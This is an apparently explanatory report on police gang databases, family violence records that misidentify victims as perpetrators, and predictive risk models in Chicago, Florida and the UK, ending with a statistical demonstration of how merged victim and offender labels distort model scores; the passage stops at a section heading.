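In February 2022 the human rights group Liberty brought a legal challenge on behalf of the musician Awate Suleiman and the community organisation UNJUST UK. The Met settled that November, shortly before the hearing. According to Liberty's *Met to overhaul 'racist' Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022), it admitted that it had operated the database unlawfully and agreed to remove most of the people on it. It had already removed more than 1,100 by then, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*.

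Suleiman himself had never been on the Met's gang database. When he asked, the Met would "neither confirm nor deny" that he was listed, and he learned the answer only through the court case, BBC News reported in *Met Police scraps controversial gang database*. Such secrecy makes errors hard to correct, since a victim can't dispute an entry he doesn't know about.

The Met stopped using the Gangs Matrix on 13 February 2024. It planned to destroy the data on 13 February 2025, and kept it until then only so that people could ask what it had held on them. John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, said his office had "always been concerned" that such a database could be unfair, according to Police Professional's *MPS to decommission Gangs Violence Matrix*.

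The Met replaced it by adapting an existing tool, the Violence Harm Assessment, which it describes as a list of the most harmful violent offenders, drawn mainly from crime reports on knife crime, gun crime, aggravated burglary and homicide. Each person is scored individually, and inclusion no longer depends on gang membership. Having a relative or friend on the list isn't a reason for inclusion either. The points from a crime report fall by a third after twelve months. The Met doesn't share the list outside the force, although officers may still refer vulnerable or exploited people for support.

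The police now add and remove people quickly. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026), the assessment covered 1,632 people on 3 July 2026, 371 of them in prison. Since early March, 770 people had been added and 710 removed. The list must therefore have held about 1,570 people in March, about 45% of whom were gone four months later. Outdated entries should be a much smaller problem than they were on the Gangs Matrix, where people stayed for years.

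The new list also has a clearer target, because the Met presents it as a list of offenders. But some of the old ambiguity remains, because the Met also says that the tool covers people "involved, or likely to be involved, in violence", which fits a likely stabbing victim as well as a likely attacker.

### Unsupported entries in California

CalGang, a database that police agencies across California share, held about 150,000 suspected gang members in the mid-2010s, some 40 times as many as the Gangs Matrix at its peak. For its 2016 report *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System*, the California State Auditor, which reviews public bodies for the state legislature, selected 100 people whom four agencies, including the Los Angeles Police Department, had entered and searched the agencies' files for the evidence. An agency normally had to show that a person met at least two criteria, such as admitting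 gang membership, having gang tattoos or associating with known members.

The files did not support including 13 of the 100 people. The auditors also checked the individual criteria and found inadequate support for 131 of 563, or 23%. This rate is higher because someone with three criteria on file could still qualify if one was unsupported.

The 13% is not a reliable estimate for the whole state, because the auditors examined only four agencies. Even with a purely random sample of 100, the plausible range would be roughly 7% to 21%.

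The best-known finding is that CalGang contained 42 people who, by their recorded dates of birth, were less than a year old when the police entered them. For 28 of them, the stated grounds included having admitted to being gang members. Presumably somebody had typed the wrong dates. A simple automatic check would have caught every case, but CalGang's own reviewers were unlikely to, because they looked at only about 0.2% of the records each year, or around 300 people. At that rate, a full review would take 500 years.

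This is mainly evidence of unsupported entries and careless data entry. The auditors checked whether an agency could prove that someone met the criteria for gang membership, not whether he had attacked people or been attacked. Some of the 13 may have been victims, such as a boy seen with gang members who were extorting money from him, but the audit doesn't give enough information to tell. The ICO found the confusion of roles in London because it examined what other agencies learned about people from the list, as well as whether the police had evidence.

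### Chicago and New York

In 2019, Chicago's Inspector General, whose office later criticised the city's risk scores for merging victims and offenders, reported on the police department's gang records. Officers had recorded gang membership in many separate systems. The largest held cards that officers filled in when they arrested someone. Since 1997 they had used these cards to label more than 134,000 people as gang members, about 95% of them Black or Latino. For more than 15,000 of these people, the cards named no particular gang and gave no reason for the label. Some officers had typed insults such as "scum bag" in the occupation field. More than 500 outside agencies had access to the department's gang information.

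These failures resemble CalGang's, but they also include open contempt for some of the people listed. Officers fill in an arrest card for someone they suspect of something, so the cards are less likely than the Gangs Matrix to include people known only as victims. This doesn't help if the officer arrested the wrong person in a fight.

In 2023, New York City's Inspector General for the police reported on the police department's Criminal Group Database, which listed about 16,000 people, 99% of them Black or Hispanic. Officers could add anyone who had admitted gang membership, including in a social media post, or who met a combination of weaker criteria, such as wearing gang colours and spending time at a gang location. The Inspector General criticised the documentation behind entries and recommended tighter rules, but did not find enough evidence to link being in the database with identifiable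 harm to individuals. These findings are milder than the ICO's on London, and they concern the quality of the evidence for membership. Colours and locations are weak evidence that someone is in a gang, and they don't show whether that person has hurt anyone or been hurt.

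## How does a victim come to be recorded as the perpetrator?

Police who attend a family violence incident in Victoria, Australia, must name a perpetrator even when they can't tell who it was. When officers have to record both a victim and a perpetrator, they can put the two people the wrong way round. Gang databases have different errors, mostly merged roles or people listed without evidence.

The fullest account of how victims come to be recorded as perpetrators is the Family Violence Reform Implementation Monitor's *Monitoring Victoria's Family Violence Reforms* (2021). The Monitor, an independent officer of the state parliament, checked whether the government and its agencies were carrying out reforms. The 2021 investigation focused on women in relationships with men because services raised that problem most. The same error also occurs in same-sex couples and between parents and children.

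### From the call-out to the database

Officers complete a Family Violence Report for every incident. At the start of the risk assessment, they name a "respondent" (the presumed perpetrator) and an "affected family member" (the presumed victim). They can name more than one respondent only if several people attacked the same victim. The police manual tells them to look for whoever has caused the most harm, fear or intimidation over the whole relationship, who may not be the person who struck last. If they are still unsure, it tells them to treat the person who seems more frightened and more in need of protection as the victim.

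Officers generally speak to both people, but Victoria Police estimated that in about a third of cases they speak only to the person they believe to be the victim. If they are wrong, the real victim has no chance to give her side before police name her as the respondent. Some women had called the police themselves but were hiding or had left by the time officers arrived. They learned they had been named as respondents when police served them with court papers.

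The form has a separate place for crimes, so an officer can record that a woman committed an assault while resisting her partner and still name her as the person who needs protection. But the Monitor found that officers usually list the same person as both the respondent and the offender, even if they know that the offender is the victim in the relationship.

A sergeant then approves the report, and it stays permanently in the police database, LEAP. The police may also issue a safety notice, which can exclude the respondent from her home, and may apply to a court for an intervention order. Breaching the order can lead to criminal charges.

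In one case from a community legal centre, officers found two women, Tracey and Celina, punching each other outside their house. (The Monitor changed all the names.) Celina had a history of violence towards Tracey, but the officers didn't ask about the past. They named Tracey as the respondent, although they noted that they could not determine the predominant aggressor. Anyone who uses only the "respondent" label will miss that doubt.

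### Why the errors follow a pattern

Some victims are much more likely than others to end up as respondents. One reason is that some fight back, and an officer can see an injury more easily than years of threats and control over money. A woman called Susan told the Monitor that her husband held her down and strangled her. She broke his finger getting his hand off her neck, then stabbed him in the shoulder with a steak knife. The police arrested her, and she later pleaded guilty so that her children wouldn't have to testify.

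Demeanour also misleads officers. When police reached Isobel's home, she was bleeding, locked out and very distressed, while her boyfriend sat calmly on the couch. They decided she was the aggressor. Police training materials warn recruits that victims can be angry and emotional and perpetrators calm and charming, but the warning evidently doesn't always work. Chloe, who drank to cope with her partner's abuse, told officers that he had assaulted her. They noted that she was covered in bruises, but judged her to be drunk and named her as the respondent.

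Women who speak little English may be unable to explain what happened, or may fear deportation if they do. In some cases officers used the abuser as the interpreter, against police policy. Many Aboriginal women distrust the police and fear that child protection workers will take their children. Aboriginal women also suffer head injuries from assault at 69 times the rate of other women, and a brain injury can make it harder to give a clear account. Some officers interviewed Aboriginal women in front of the perpetrator.

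Abusers can exploit all of this. Caroline's husband left with the children, applied for an order against her at the local police station, and told child protection and her mental health service that she was psychotic. Sally's former partner was a police officer, and his colleagues served her with the papers.

These accounts come from the women or their lawyers, without the other side's version, and they can't show how common each cause is. But they fit what the services told the Monitor, and they suggest that the errors in the labels are systematic. A model trained on such reports could learn to treat drunkenness or poor English as a sign that someone is the perpetrator.

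### How often does it happen?

Estimates of the share of women misidentified among those police name as respondents range from about a tenth to about half. The figures below come from the 2021 investigation and the Monitor's *Key statistics relating to women as respondents, and indicators of their misidentification*. The counts behind the legal service's figure come from *Harm in the Name of Safety* (Malins and Caulfield, 2025).

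| Estimated share misidentified | How it was made | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 12% of female respondents | Police reviewed a sample of their own reports from 2020 | They classed a further 35.2% as "borderline" |
| 48% of reports naming a woman | University of Melbourne researchers reviewed reports from late 2015 to 2017 | Older reports, from one part of Melbourne |
| 58% of clients named as the aggressor | Women's Legal Service Victoria checked intake forms from early 2018 | Only 55 women, all of whom had legal help |
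| 30–50% of female respondents seen | Staff at selected support services gave their impressions | No systematic count |

The police applied their 12% figure to violence between intimate partners. If they had counted every borderline case as an error, their figure would have been 47%, almost the same as the university's. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the reports came from different years and places, but much of the disagreement could be about borderline cases.

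The legal service helped 312 women with intervention orders. Of these, 55 were named as the aggressor, and the service judged that at least 32 of the 55 were really victims. Those 32 are 10% of the 312 women but 58% of those named as aggressors. The Monitor's statistics sheet gives the 10% as a share of female respondents, which doesn't match these counts. The Monitor also applied a rate of 10% to the 22,787 incidents in 2020 with a female respondent, and estimated that at least 2,279 were errors. The police estimate would support a number of that size, but the legal service's data would not.

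A later summary, Parliament of Victoria's *Building the evidence base on family violence*, puts the error at 10–12% of police family violence reports but leaves out that this rate applies only to reports that name a woman. Victoria Police responded to 94,170 incidents in 2023, according to Parliament of Victoria's *Victoria expands legal definition of family violence* (2026). Applying the rate to all of them would give more than 9,000 errors a year, roughly four times as many as applying it only to reports that name a woman.

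The state's Crime Statistics Agency found that 58.7% of the women named as respondents in 2020 had been recorded as victims of family violence in the previous five years, compared with 26.7% of the men. The figure for Aboriginal women was 79.4%. These are not error rates, because many people are both victims and offenders, and women are more often victims of family violence. Another figure suggests error more strongly: 31.3% of the women had been recorded as victims of the same person they were now supposed to have abused. Some of those couples may have been violent to each other, but in other cases the police probably named the wrong person on one of the occasions.

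The number of Aboriginal women named as respondents rose by 44% between 2016 and 2020, compared with 27% for all women. Djirra, an Aboriginal family violence service, told the Monitor that 90% of the orders naming its clients as respondents involved misidentification or some unfairness. More recently, it said that police misidentify about one in five Aboriginal women who are victims (Ward, 2026, *Concern over greater police powers in violence reforms*). Both figures could be true, because the first covers only orders that name Djirra's clients as respondents, and many victims are never named as respondents.

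Nobody knows how often victims are recorded as perpetrators, partly because agencies haven't recorded the errors they find. In 2019–20, courts struck out, or applicants withdrew, 29.4% of applications against women and 13.3% of those against men, but the courts did not record misidentification as a reason. Some women never contest the order because they are exhausted or can't afford another day off work. A reviewer who reads only the file may also miss the worst mistakes, because if the officers spoke only to the abuser, the file contains only his story.

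### What frontline workers reported

In 2020 and 2021, Malins and Caulfield surveyed 225 people who work with victims of family violence, including support workers and lawyers. Of these, 186 (83%) had come across a case in which police wrongly identified the victim as the perpetrator, and 120 had seen it at least five times in five years.

The sample was not random. The researchers emailed the survey to services and encouraged recipients to pass it on, so people with complaints about the police may have been keener to answer. The publisher, Flat Out, is an advocacy group that wants less reliance on police in family violence cases. More importantly, 83% is a share of workers and says little about the share of call-outs that go wrong. Suppose a worker meets 15 women whom police have named as respondents, each with a 12% chance of being misidentified. The chance that at least one of them is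 really the victim is

1 − 0.88^15 ≈ 85%

So the survey result is just what one might expect if the police's own, much lower estimate were right.

The survey is more useful as evidence of what goes wrong. Before the questionnaire mentioned misidentification, 69 workers had raised it, and 19 had complained that police sided with an abuser who seemed calmer or more charming. Many also described officers who refused to reconsider when shown substantial evidence. Malins and Caulfield conclude that the errors come from institutional bias and are not really mistakes. Bias would help explain why Aboriginal and migrant women fare so badly, but a survey of workers can't separate its effects from those of manipulation by abusers or hurried police work.

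In SBS's *Family violence workers say Victoria Police misidentifying victim-survivors as perpetrators*, Victoria Police replied that they were not involved in the research, that its data came from 2020–21, and that all officers learn how to identify the predominant aggressor. The age of the data is a fair objection, but the training is a weaker defence because the Monitor found in 2021 that better guidance and training weren't consistently changing what officers did.

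### Why a wrong entry survives correction

Other agencies receive the police report and keep their own copies. These include child protection and The Orange Door, a network that takes in both victims and perpetrators of family violence. Orange Door staff can switch the two roles in their own system, but this doesn't change the police record. By several accounts, child protection workers tend to accept the police's decision. When Chloe's former partner disappeared with their children, the department found the children but at first refused to return them to her, partly because of the inaccurate record of violence. A court returned them after a duty lawyer explained the mistake.

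Police can write a new report with the roles corrected and link it to the old one, although the Monitor heard that they rarely did. Even then, the original stays in LEAP, and lawyers can subpoena it for a custody dispute. Officers who look up a woman's history on the way to another incident will also see that she was once a respondent, and will learn of the correction only if they read further. This makes them more likely to misidentify her again.

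A false entry can also lead to later entries that are accurate. At Isobel's first hearing, her lawyer and the magistrate agreed that police had misidentified her, but the court adjourned the case for a safety assessment. The police told her it would all be dealt with, so she missed the next hearing, and the court made an order against her. If she had then broken the order by replying to a message from her ex-boyfriend, the police could have accurately recorded a breach, and an auditor who checked only that entry would have found no error.

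The Monitor accepted that there are good reasons to keep the original observations. The proposal was to amend the headline entry so that a person no longer appears as a respondent, while preserving the underlying history.

Progress has been slow. Victoria Police's *Predominant aggressor* now explains how people and services can report a suspected error. A supervisor reviews the case and replies in writing, and the police may then update their records, withdraw an application for an order and notify other agencies. But in November 2025, four years after the Monitor called for an urgent review of LEAP, the state's Attorney-General said police were still "scoping options to label instances of misidentification" in it. Rachel Payne, the member of parliament who had asked how the government would track the problem, published the answer in *Misidentification of family violence aggressors* (2025).

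In February 2026 Victoria enacted a law that requires police and courts to consider possible misidentification, including by looking at the history of the relationship and whether someone acted in self-protection. No to Violence's *Data Reform Offers Opportunity to Strengthen Family Violence Responses in Victoria* reports that the government has also promised a system-wide correction process by 2027, with data on how common the errors are. In the Federation of Community Legal Centres' *Community legal centres welcome reform that will reduce the risk of misidentification* (2026), Djirra's chief executive welcomed the law but said that misidentification of Aboriginal women was still rising. Without reliable counts from before the law, it will be hard to tell whether it works.

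### Coerced offences in England and Wales

Similar reversals happen in England and Wales, where abusers make counter-allegations against their victims. For *They were victims of domestic abuse. They ended up under arrest*, Norris (2026) obtained data from 11 police forces under freedom of information laws. Half of the women arrested for coercive control, a pattern of domination within a relationship, had been identified as potential victims of domestic abuse. As in Victoria, some may have been both victims and perpetrators.

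Norris also looked at women who commit crimes under pressure from an abuser. Prosecutors charged one of them, a police officer called "Olivia", with misconduct in public office over something she said a controlling colleague had coerced her into. As with children whom gangs force to carry drugs, the record of the offence can be true and still leave out the coercion. This differs from a record that swaps the victim and the perpetrator.

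Of more than 4,000 women arrested for carrying or handling drugs, weapons or stolen goods, a fifth had a police flag for risk of domestic abuse. The flag doesn't show that anyone forced these women to offend. A fifth also isn't obviously high, since Norris cites a figure of 25% for people in the general population who have experienced domestic abuse. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because police know about only some abuse, and a woman who is afraid of her partner may not tell the officer who arrests her.

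## What happened when police used such records to predict violence?

Chicago's police first used a model to list people likely to be killed. People on the list were no safer than similar people who weren't on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Later versions of the model scored almost 400,000 people, and the police used the scores both to offer help and to seek tougher prosecution. A Florida sheriff and the UK Ministry of Justice instead tried to predict who would commit crimes, and critics objected to their use of victims' records.

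### Chicago's first list

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the Chicago model with the help of $3.8 million in federal grants to the police. The first five produced the Strategic Subject List. The sixth, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, replaced it in January 2019 and lasted until that November. The Chicago Office of Inspector General describes all six versions as predicting who would become a "party to violence".

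The programme's stated aim was to find people at risk of taking part in gun violence as victims or perpetrators. But the formula in the first version predicted only who would be killed, not who would commit violence, as Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) explain in *Predictions put into practice*. They worked for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the police had hired to evaluate the programme.

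The formula counted a person's links, through arrests, to people who later became homicide victims. Suppose the police arrest Andre and Ben together, and somebody later kills Ben. Andre has a direct link to a victim. If the police have also arrested Carl with Andre, Carl has an indirect link. The formula added up both kinds of link over five years, giving recent ones more weight. The predicted risk rose along a curve that got steeper as the links increased, and for some people it reached thousands of times the general public's risk. Saunders and colleagues suspected that these figures came more from the shape of the curve than from real danger, and the developers capped them at "500+".

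In March 2013, police headquarters sent district commanders a list of 426 people. Each of the 22 districts was supposed to get its 20 highest scorers, plus anyone else who scored 500 or more. But headquarters staff also used police intelligence to choose the names, and they left out some people with very high scores.

Commanders received no specific instructions on what to do with the list. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and watched 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings. Nobody mentioned the list in 69% of them. When senior officers did give advice, it included finding ways to detain listed people long-term instead of arresting them for minor offences and having to release them at once.

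The formula was meant to find likely homicide victims, but most districts used it mainly to increase their contact with patrol officers. Seven districts sent officers to look for the people on the list, usually at home, ten told officers to approach listed people if they noticed them, and five did some of both. One district also delivered letters warning people that they were at heightened risk of being killed. The commander or a deputy brought each letter with someone from a non-profit that coordinates services for former offenders.

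### Did the first list reduce violence?

Chicago had about 38 homicides a month between 2004 and early 2014. After the list came out, there were 3.9 fewer a month than the earlier pattern predicted, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 7.6. Saunders and colleagues repeated the calculation using fake start dates before and after the real one and found significant drops at those dates too. They concluded that the list had not caused the drop, since homicides were already declining.

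They also compared the 426 people with others who weren't on the list. The police had refused to assign people at random, but many unlisted people had scores as high as those of listed people. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave each unlisted person a weight of

w = p / (1 − p)

where p is the estimated probability that someone with that person's record would be on the list. An unlisted man with an 80% chance of being listed counts four times, and one with a 20% chance counts a quarter of a time. Before weighting, the unlisted people had an average of 11.3 previous arrests, compared with 18.9 for those on the list. Weighting raised the unlisted average to 18.1. It also made the two groups similar in age, race and earlier victimisation. Listed people still had higher risk scores, which the researchers adjusted for separately.

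Over the following year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find leads for unsolved cases.

The finding on homicide is weaker than it sounds. Saunders and colleagues mention 1% a year as a possible risk for someone at "very high risk" of homicide. At that rate, about four of the 426 would die in a year without the programme, and there would be about a 20% chance of two or fewer deaths. The study could therefore easily have missed a programme that halved the number of deaths. Non-fatal shootings are more common, so the lack of a visible benefit there is more informative.

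Another possible explanation for the extra arrests is that headquarters staff, who picked names partly on intelligence, favoured men they already suspected of shootings. The listed group would then have contained more shooters from the start, even if its arrest records matched the comparison group's. Weighting could not have corrected for this, because it balances only what researchers can measure. Headquarters would have been using a forecast of who would become a victim as a guide to who would offend, much as the officers looking for leads may have done.

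### From likely victims to one score for everyone

By its fifth version, the model predicted whether a person would be involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator, within the next 18 months. Several of its inputs recorded violence the person had suffered, and others recorded arrests. The table gives the inputs to the last two versions.

| Input | Role it records | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
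| Times shot | Victim | Yes | Yes |
| Times a victim of aggravated battery or assault | Victim | Yes | Yes |
| Arrests for violence | Suspect | Yes | Yes |
| Arrests for unlawful use of a weapon | Suspect | Yes | Yes |
| Drug arrests | Suspect | Yes | No |
| Gang affiliation | None | Yes | No |
| Age at latest arrest | None | Yes | Yes |
| Trend in crime incidents | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

The last input is unclear because official descriptions of it differ. The Inspector General describes it as a trend in "involvement in crime incidents", which could include being a victim. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, a public dataset with the names removed, describes it as a trend in "recent criminal activity". The police never explained how they calculated it, according to Posadas's analysis for the research group Upturn, *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (2017).

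Version 5 gave scores from 0 to 500, and the police said they paid closer attention to people who scored 250 or above. In the public dataset, 287,404 of the 398,684 people (72%) scored over 250, so the threshold was hardly selective. Posadas found that age alone accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores. Young people are more likely both to shoot someone and to get shot, so a score that mostly measures youth can't do much to separate likely shooters from likely victims.

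The very highest scores may have been more useful. Posadas cites a New York Times analysis in which the 1,400 people with the highest scores were involved in less than 20% of Chicago's gun violence in 2016. If the figure was close to 20%, that would be a very large share for about one in 2,000 Chicagoans. But the scores used data through July 2016, so some of those shootings may have contributed to the scores that seemed to predict them.

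### Who got a score?

According to the Inspector General, the model scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, for any offence. By July 2018 this came to 399,412 people, slightly more than the public dataset contains. The sixth version covered 313,513 people in March 2019 and sorted them into risk tiers.

Victims with no arrest got no score, because the police gave permanent identification numbers only to people they had arrested and fingerprinted. A driver arrested for speeding could have a score while someone recovering from a gunshot wound did not. Saunders and colleagues report that 79% of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the year after the first list came out had a criminal history. The other 85 or so probably wouldn't have received a score from a model of this kind, however much danger they were in.

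Posadas reached a very different conclusion about who was in the data, counting 133,474 people who had never been arrested. About 127,500 of them had never been shot either, and around 90,000 of those scored over 250. If that count is right, the police were scoring many people with no criminal record, and Posadas wondered whether officers had fingerprinted them for some reason other than an arrest.

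More likely, these people had been arrested only for things that the model didn't count. The city describes the dataset as a listing of arrest data, but its arrest counts cover only violence, drugs and weapons. Someone whose only arrest was for shoplifting would have a zero in all three. The model also used everyone's age at their latest arrest. If a third of the people in the dataset had never been arrested, a third of those ages should have been missing, but the Inspector General found that missing ages and similar faults affected only a small percentage of people.

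"Never arrested" also seems to have more than one meaning in Posadas's figures. Subtracting the people who had been neither arrested nor shot from all those never arrested leaves about 6,000 who had been shot but never arrested. Yet Posadas counts only 823 people without an arrest who had been victims of a shooting, battery or assault. Neither the city nor the Inspector General has confirmed that some offences went uncounted, but that explanation fits the rest of the evidence much better than the idea that a large group had no arrests.

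Even if "never arrested" is wrong, the police's threshold did little to distinguish between people. About 70% of those with no counted arrest and no gunshot wound scored over 250, compared with 73% of everyone else. Among the 823 victims with no counted arrest, 763 (93%) scored over 250. Being a victim of violence therefore seems to have pushed people over the threshold, although the victims may also have been younger.

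### Help and prosecution from the same score

A high score could lead to a "custom notification", a visit by police officers, social workers and community leaders who offered help and warned the person about the risk of prosecution. The police made more than 1,400 of these visits between 2013 and 2016, but nobody has published how many resulted from a score.

District commanders could also use the score as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution and longer imprisonment of repeat offenders. The score was also part of the department's wider strategy against gangs. The county sheriff, however, used the scores for a voluntary programme that taught people in custody to manage anger and resolve conflicts.

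Even the notification visits could be punitive, because the police could seek harsher charges against someone they had visited and later arrested. For example, a 20-year-old might have a high score partly because he has been shot, and might accept a visit and an offer of counselling. If officers later caught him carrying a gun for protection, he could face a more serious charge than a man with the same gun who was never visited.

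Officers often misunderstood who had a score. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were gang members. In Version 5, the police had confirmed gang membership for 64,947 people, or 16.3% of those with scores. The commander's estimate also included associates, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Several senior staff thought the police used the model only for notification visits, although official orders also linked it to prosecution and gang enforcement. The only training material for commanders dated from the third version, and two commanders told the Inspector General they didn't know of any formal training.

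All sworn officers could see the scores, whatever their duties. Posadas reports that the police had told officers to leave scores out of their reports, but the Inspector General found that arrest reports began mentioning them in March 2015. Anyone outside the department with access to those reports could then see the scores. Senior police staff also said no other agency had the scores, but the sheriff had them under a written agreement and prosecutors sometimes received them.

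The Inspector General called the scores too unreliable to base police decisions on. The police had left them unchanged from August 2016 to January 2019, so a man scored at 19 would still have had a 19-year-old's score at 21. Some records showed criminal activity after the person's date of death. An arrest counted the same whether the person was convicted or released without charge, which would have penalised a victim arrested by mistake. Extra police attention to high scorers could also lead to arrests that raised their scores again.

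By the time RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the police were already using the fifth. According to the Inspector General, neither the police nor RAND evaluated Versions 2 to 5. So there is good evidence that the first list didn't noticeably protect people, but much less evidence about how the later scores affected anyone. Nobody has counted the likely victims who faced tougher prosecution because of their scores. The advice to consider whether a score means victim, offender or both came in January 2020, after the police had shut the programme down.

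### Abused children on a Florida sheriff's list

The Tampa Bay Times reported that the sheriff's office in Pasco County built its list of 420 schoolchildren from its own records of things like runaways and curfew violations, the state's child welfare files, and school data on grades, attendance and discipline. The office rated children in 16 categories as "on track", "at risk", "off track" or "critical". Abuse was enough for an "at risk" rating, but so was getting a single D, missing school three times in a quarter or having a parent go to prison.

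The 420 students on the list were at most 1.4% of the more than 30,000 in the schools involved. Far more students must have received a D, so one "at risk" rating can't have been enough to put a child on the list. The sheriff's office refused to release the list, so outsiders can't tell how many children were on it mainly because somebody had abused them.

The office replied that it used the list only to help school-based deputies offer "mentorship" and "resources", such as taking children fishing and giving clothes to those in need. It said that only those deputies and one analyst could see the names, and that it had obtained the data lawfully. But in its manual, the office told the deputies to use their relationships with students to look for "the seeds of criminal activity". In the summer of 2011, deputies made hundreds of home visits to at-risk children. They offered support, but they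 also asked the children about local crimes and arrested some for breaking curfew or probation orders.

Both accounts could be true, since a deputy can take a boy fishing and also ask him what his cousin has been doing. That makes it risky for an abused child to accept the help. The office didn't tell families about the list, and the schools superintendent said he hadn't known that the office was using school data this way. After the reporters began asking questions, the office started drafting a policy with more emphasis on support.

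Four residents sued the sheriff in 2021 over a related programme, in which deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people the office had scored as likely offenders. The sheriff's office settled in December 2024 and admitted violating the residents' constitutional rights. The case concerned the visits, not the school list, so it did not resolve whether the sheriff could lawfully use records of abuse to single out children.

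### Whose records did the UK homicide project use?

In April 2025 the civil liberties charity Statewatch revealed that the UK's Ministry of Justice was working on a "Homicide Prediction Project". Statewatch had obtained the ministry's data-sharing agreement with Greater Manchester Police. According to the agreement, the force shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including suspects, victims, witnesses, missing people and people with safeguarding concerns. The data also included markers of mental illness, addiction and self-harm.

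The Ministry of Justice (2023) had described the project more narrowly in reply to a freedom of information request. It said the project covered only people with at least one conviction before 2015 and a full assessment by probation staff, and that it had acquired police data only for those people.

These accounts can be reconciled. A convicted burglar may also be in police files as the victim of an assault, or as a teenager who once went missing. If the force sent everything it held on people like him, the data would include victims and missing people even though everyone in it had a conviction.

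The numbers are harder to reconcile. The ministry published the results in December 2025 as *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 274,811 convicted people across England and Wales, which falls within Statewatch's range. But only 8% to 9% of them, at most about 24,000, had any data from Greater Manchester or West Midlands, the two forces that took part. If Manchester alone sent records on at least 100,000 people, most of them never reached the final study. The agreement dates from May 2023, so its range may instead describe the whole national group, or what the ministry then expected to receive. Setchi and colleagues say the police supplied much less data than expected, mainly because of rules on how long forces can keep it. A count of the people in Greater Manchester's files, with their roles,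 would resolve the discrepancy.

Whatever data the police sent, the final model had a clearer target than Chicago's. It predicted whether a person would be convicted of serious non-sexual violence between 2015 and 2024. In the group, 4.2% were. A stabbing victim with no such conviction would not count as violent.

The researchers tested 244 police variables, but adding them to the main model didn't improve its predictions. In a separate model built only on police data, the 20 most important variables were mostly about criminal history, and none counted how often a person had been a victim. But the most important variable was whether the person had been "involved in an incident" outside their probation area. "Involved" could mean as a suspect, a victim or a witness, so the inputs may still have mixed some of these roles together.

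A target based on convictions can also contain errors that began when police arrested the wrong person. The list of serious offences includes wounding, so a woman with a conviction like Susan's in Victoria could count as a violent offender. Setchi and colleagues found that "issues with relationships" predicted serious violence more strongly for women than for men. That phrase could describe either a woman who attacks her partner or one whose partner attacks her. Their results don't show how many of the convicted women had been abused, so this is only a possible source of error.

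Even among men, about four in five of those the model flagged as likely to commit serious violence had no such conviction in the nine years. Among women, it was about 14 in 15. The model was still around four times better than chance, because serious violence is rare. Setchi and colleagues stress that nobody can predict such an offence with much certainty, only that some people are more likely than others to commit one.

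People also disagreed about what the project was for. The ministry said it was "for research purposes only" and would not affect any individual's case. But Desmarais (2025) pointed out in *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* that the ministry's data protection assessment promised a final report that would consider future operational use. The published study supports both descriptions. The ministry didn't apply the predictions to anyone, but Setchi and colleagues recommend adding records of violence in prison to the risk tools that prison and probation staff use, and considering the new type of model for later versions of those tools.

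They also encourage police forces to develop their own predictors, preferably for people with at least one conviction, because models trained on police officers' judgements of people without convictions can reinforce bias. West Midlands Police was already testing a score for the harm connected with a person's current offending, but had not yet used it in operations. The force calculates the score only for people who have been charged at least once, which excludes people known only as victims or witnesses, but not victims whom officers have charged by mistake.

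## What does a model learn from labels that mix the two roles?

A model trained on a merged label learns how often people are involved in violence in any role, while one trained on records with swapped roles learns how often officers write down "perpetrator". Either model can rank groups in the reverse order of their real rates of offending, as two small invented populations show.

### What a well-fitted model predicts

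Take all the people for whom a model has exactly the same inputs, and let q be the share of them who carry the label. The model can't distinguish between these people, so it has to give them all the same prediction, p. Count the label as 1 for people who have it and 0 for everyone else. A common measure of error is the squared gap between the prediction and the label, and its average over these people is

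q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the error is smallest when p equals q. Logarithmic loss, the other usual measure, is also smallest there. A well-fitted model, one with enough flexibility and data, therefore predicts the probability of the label given the inputs.

### One label for victims and offenders

If a label covers everyone involved in violence, a well-fitted model predicts

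P(label | x) = P(victim only | x) + P(offender only | x) + P(both | x)

Here x stands for a person's inputs, P for probability, and the vertical bar for "given". People who are both victims and offenders have their own term so that nobody is counted twice. The probability of offending is the sum of the last two terms, so as a measure of offending, the score is too high by exactly the share of people who are only victims.

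Now imagine two groups of 1,000 people, where the model's only input is which group a person belongs to.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Victims only | 120 | 20 |
| Offenders only | 20 | 60 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |
| Neither | 840 | 900 |
| **Carry the merged label (the model's score)** | **160 (16%)** | **100 (10%)** |
| All offenders | 40 (4%) | 80 (8%) |
| All victims | 140 (14%) | 40 (4%) |

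The model scores A at 16% and B at 10%, although people in B are twice as likely to offend. If the police can closely watch only one group and choose the one with the higher score, they will find 40 offenders instead of the 80 in B. They will also be watching 120 people who have only been victims, instead of 20. A victim support service using the same scores would be right to choose A, which has 140 victims, while B has 40.

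The model is doing what it was trained to do, and training would penalise it for predicting the true offending rate. If it predicted 4% for group A, its average squared error on the label would be 0.149, compared with 0.134 if it predicted 16%.

The scores rank the groups in the wrong order because A's share of people who are only victims is 10 percentage points higher, while its share of offenders is only 4 points lower. If both groups had the same share of people who were only victims, the scores would still be too high but would rank the groups correctly.

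Invented numbers can't show how often real groups come out in the wrong order. The victim-offender overlap should make this less common, because the groups with the most victims will often have the most offenders too. But the overlap helps less where the two roles fall to different people. Suppose a police force labels both partners "party to family violence" in every incident between a man and a woman. Each incident adds one man and one woman to the data, so a model would score the sexes about equally, even if the man had been the attacker nine times out of ten.

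### What can anyone recover from a merged label?

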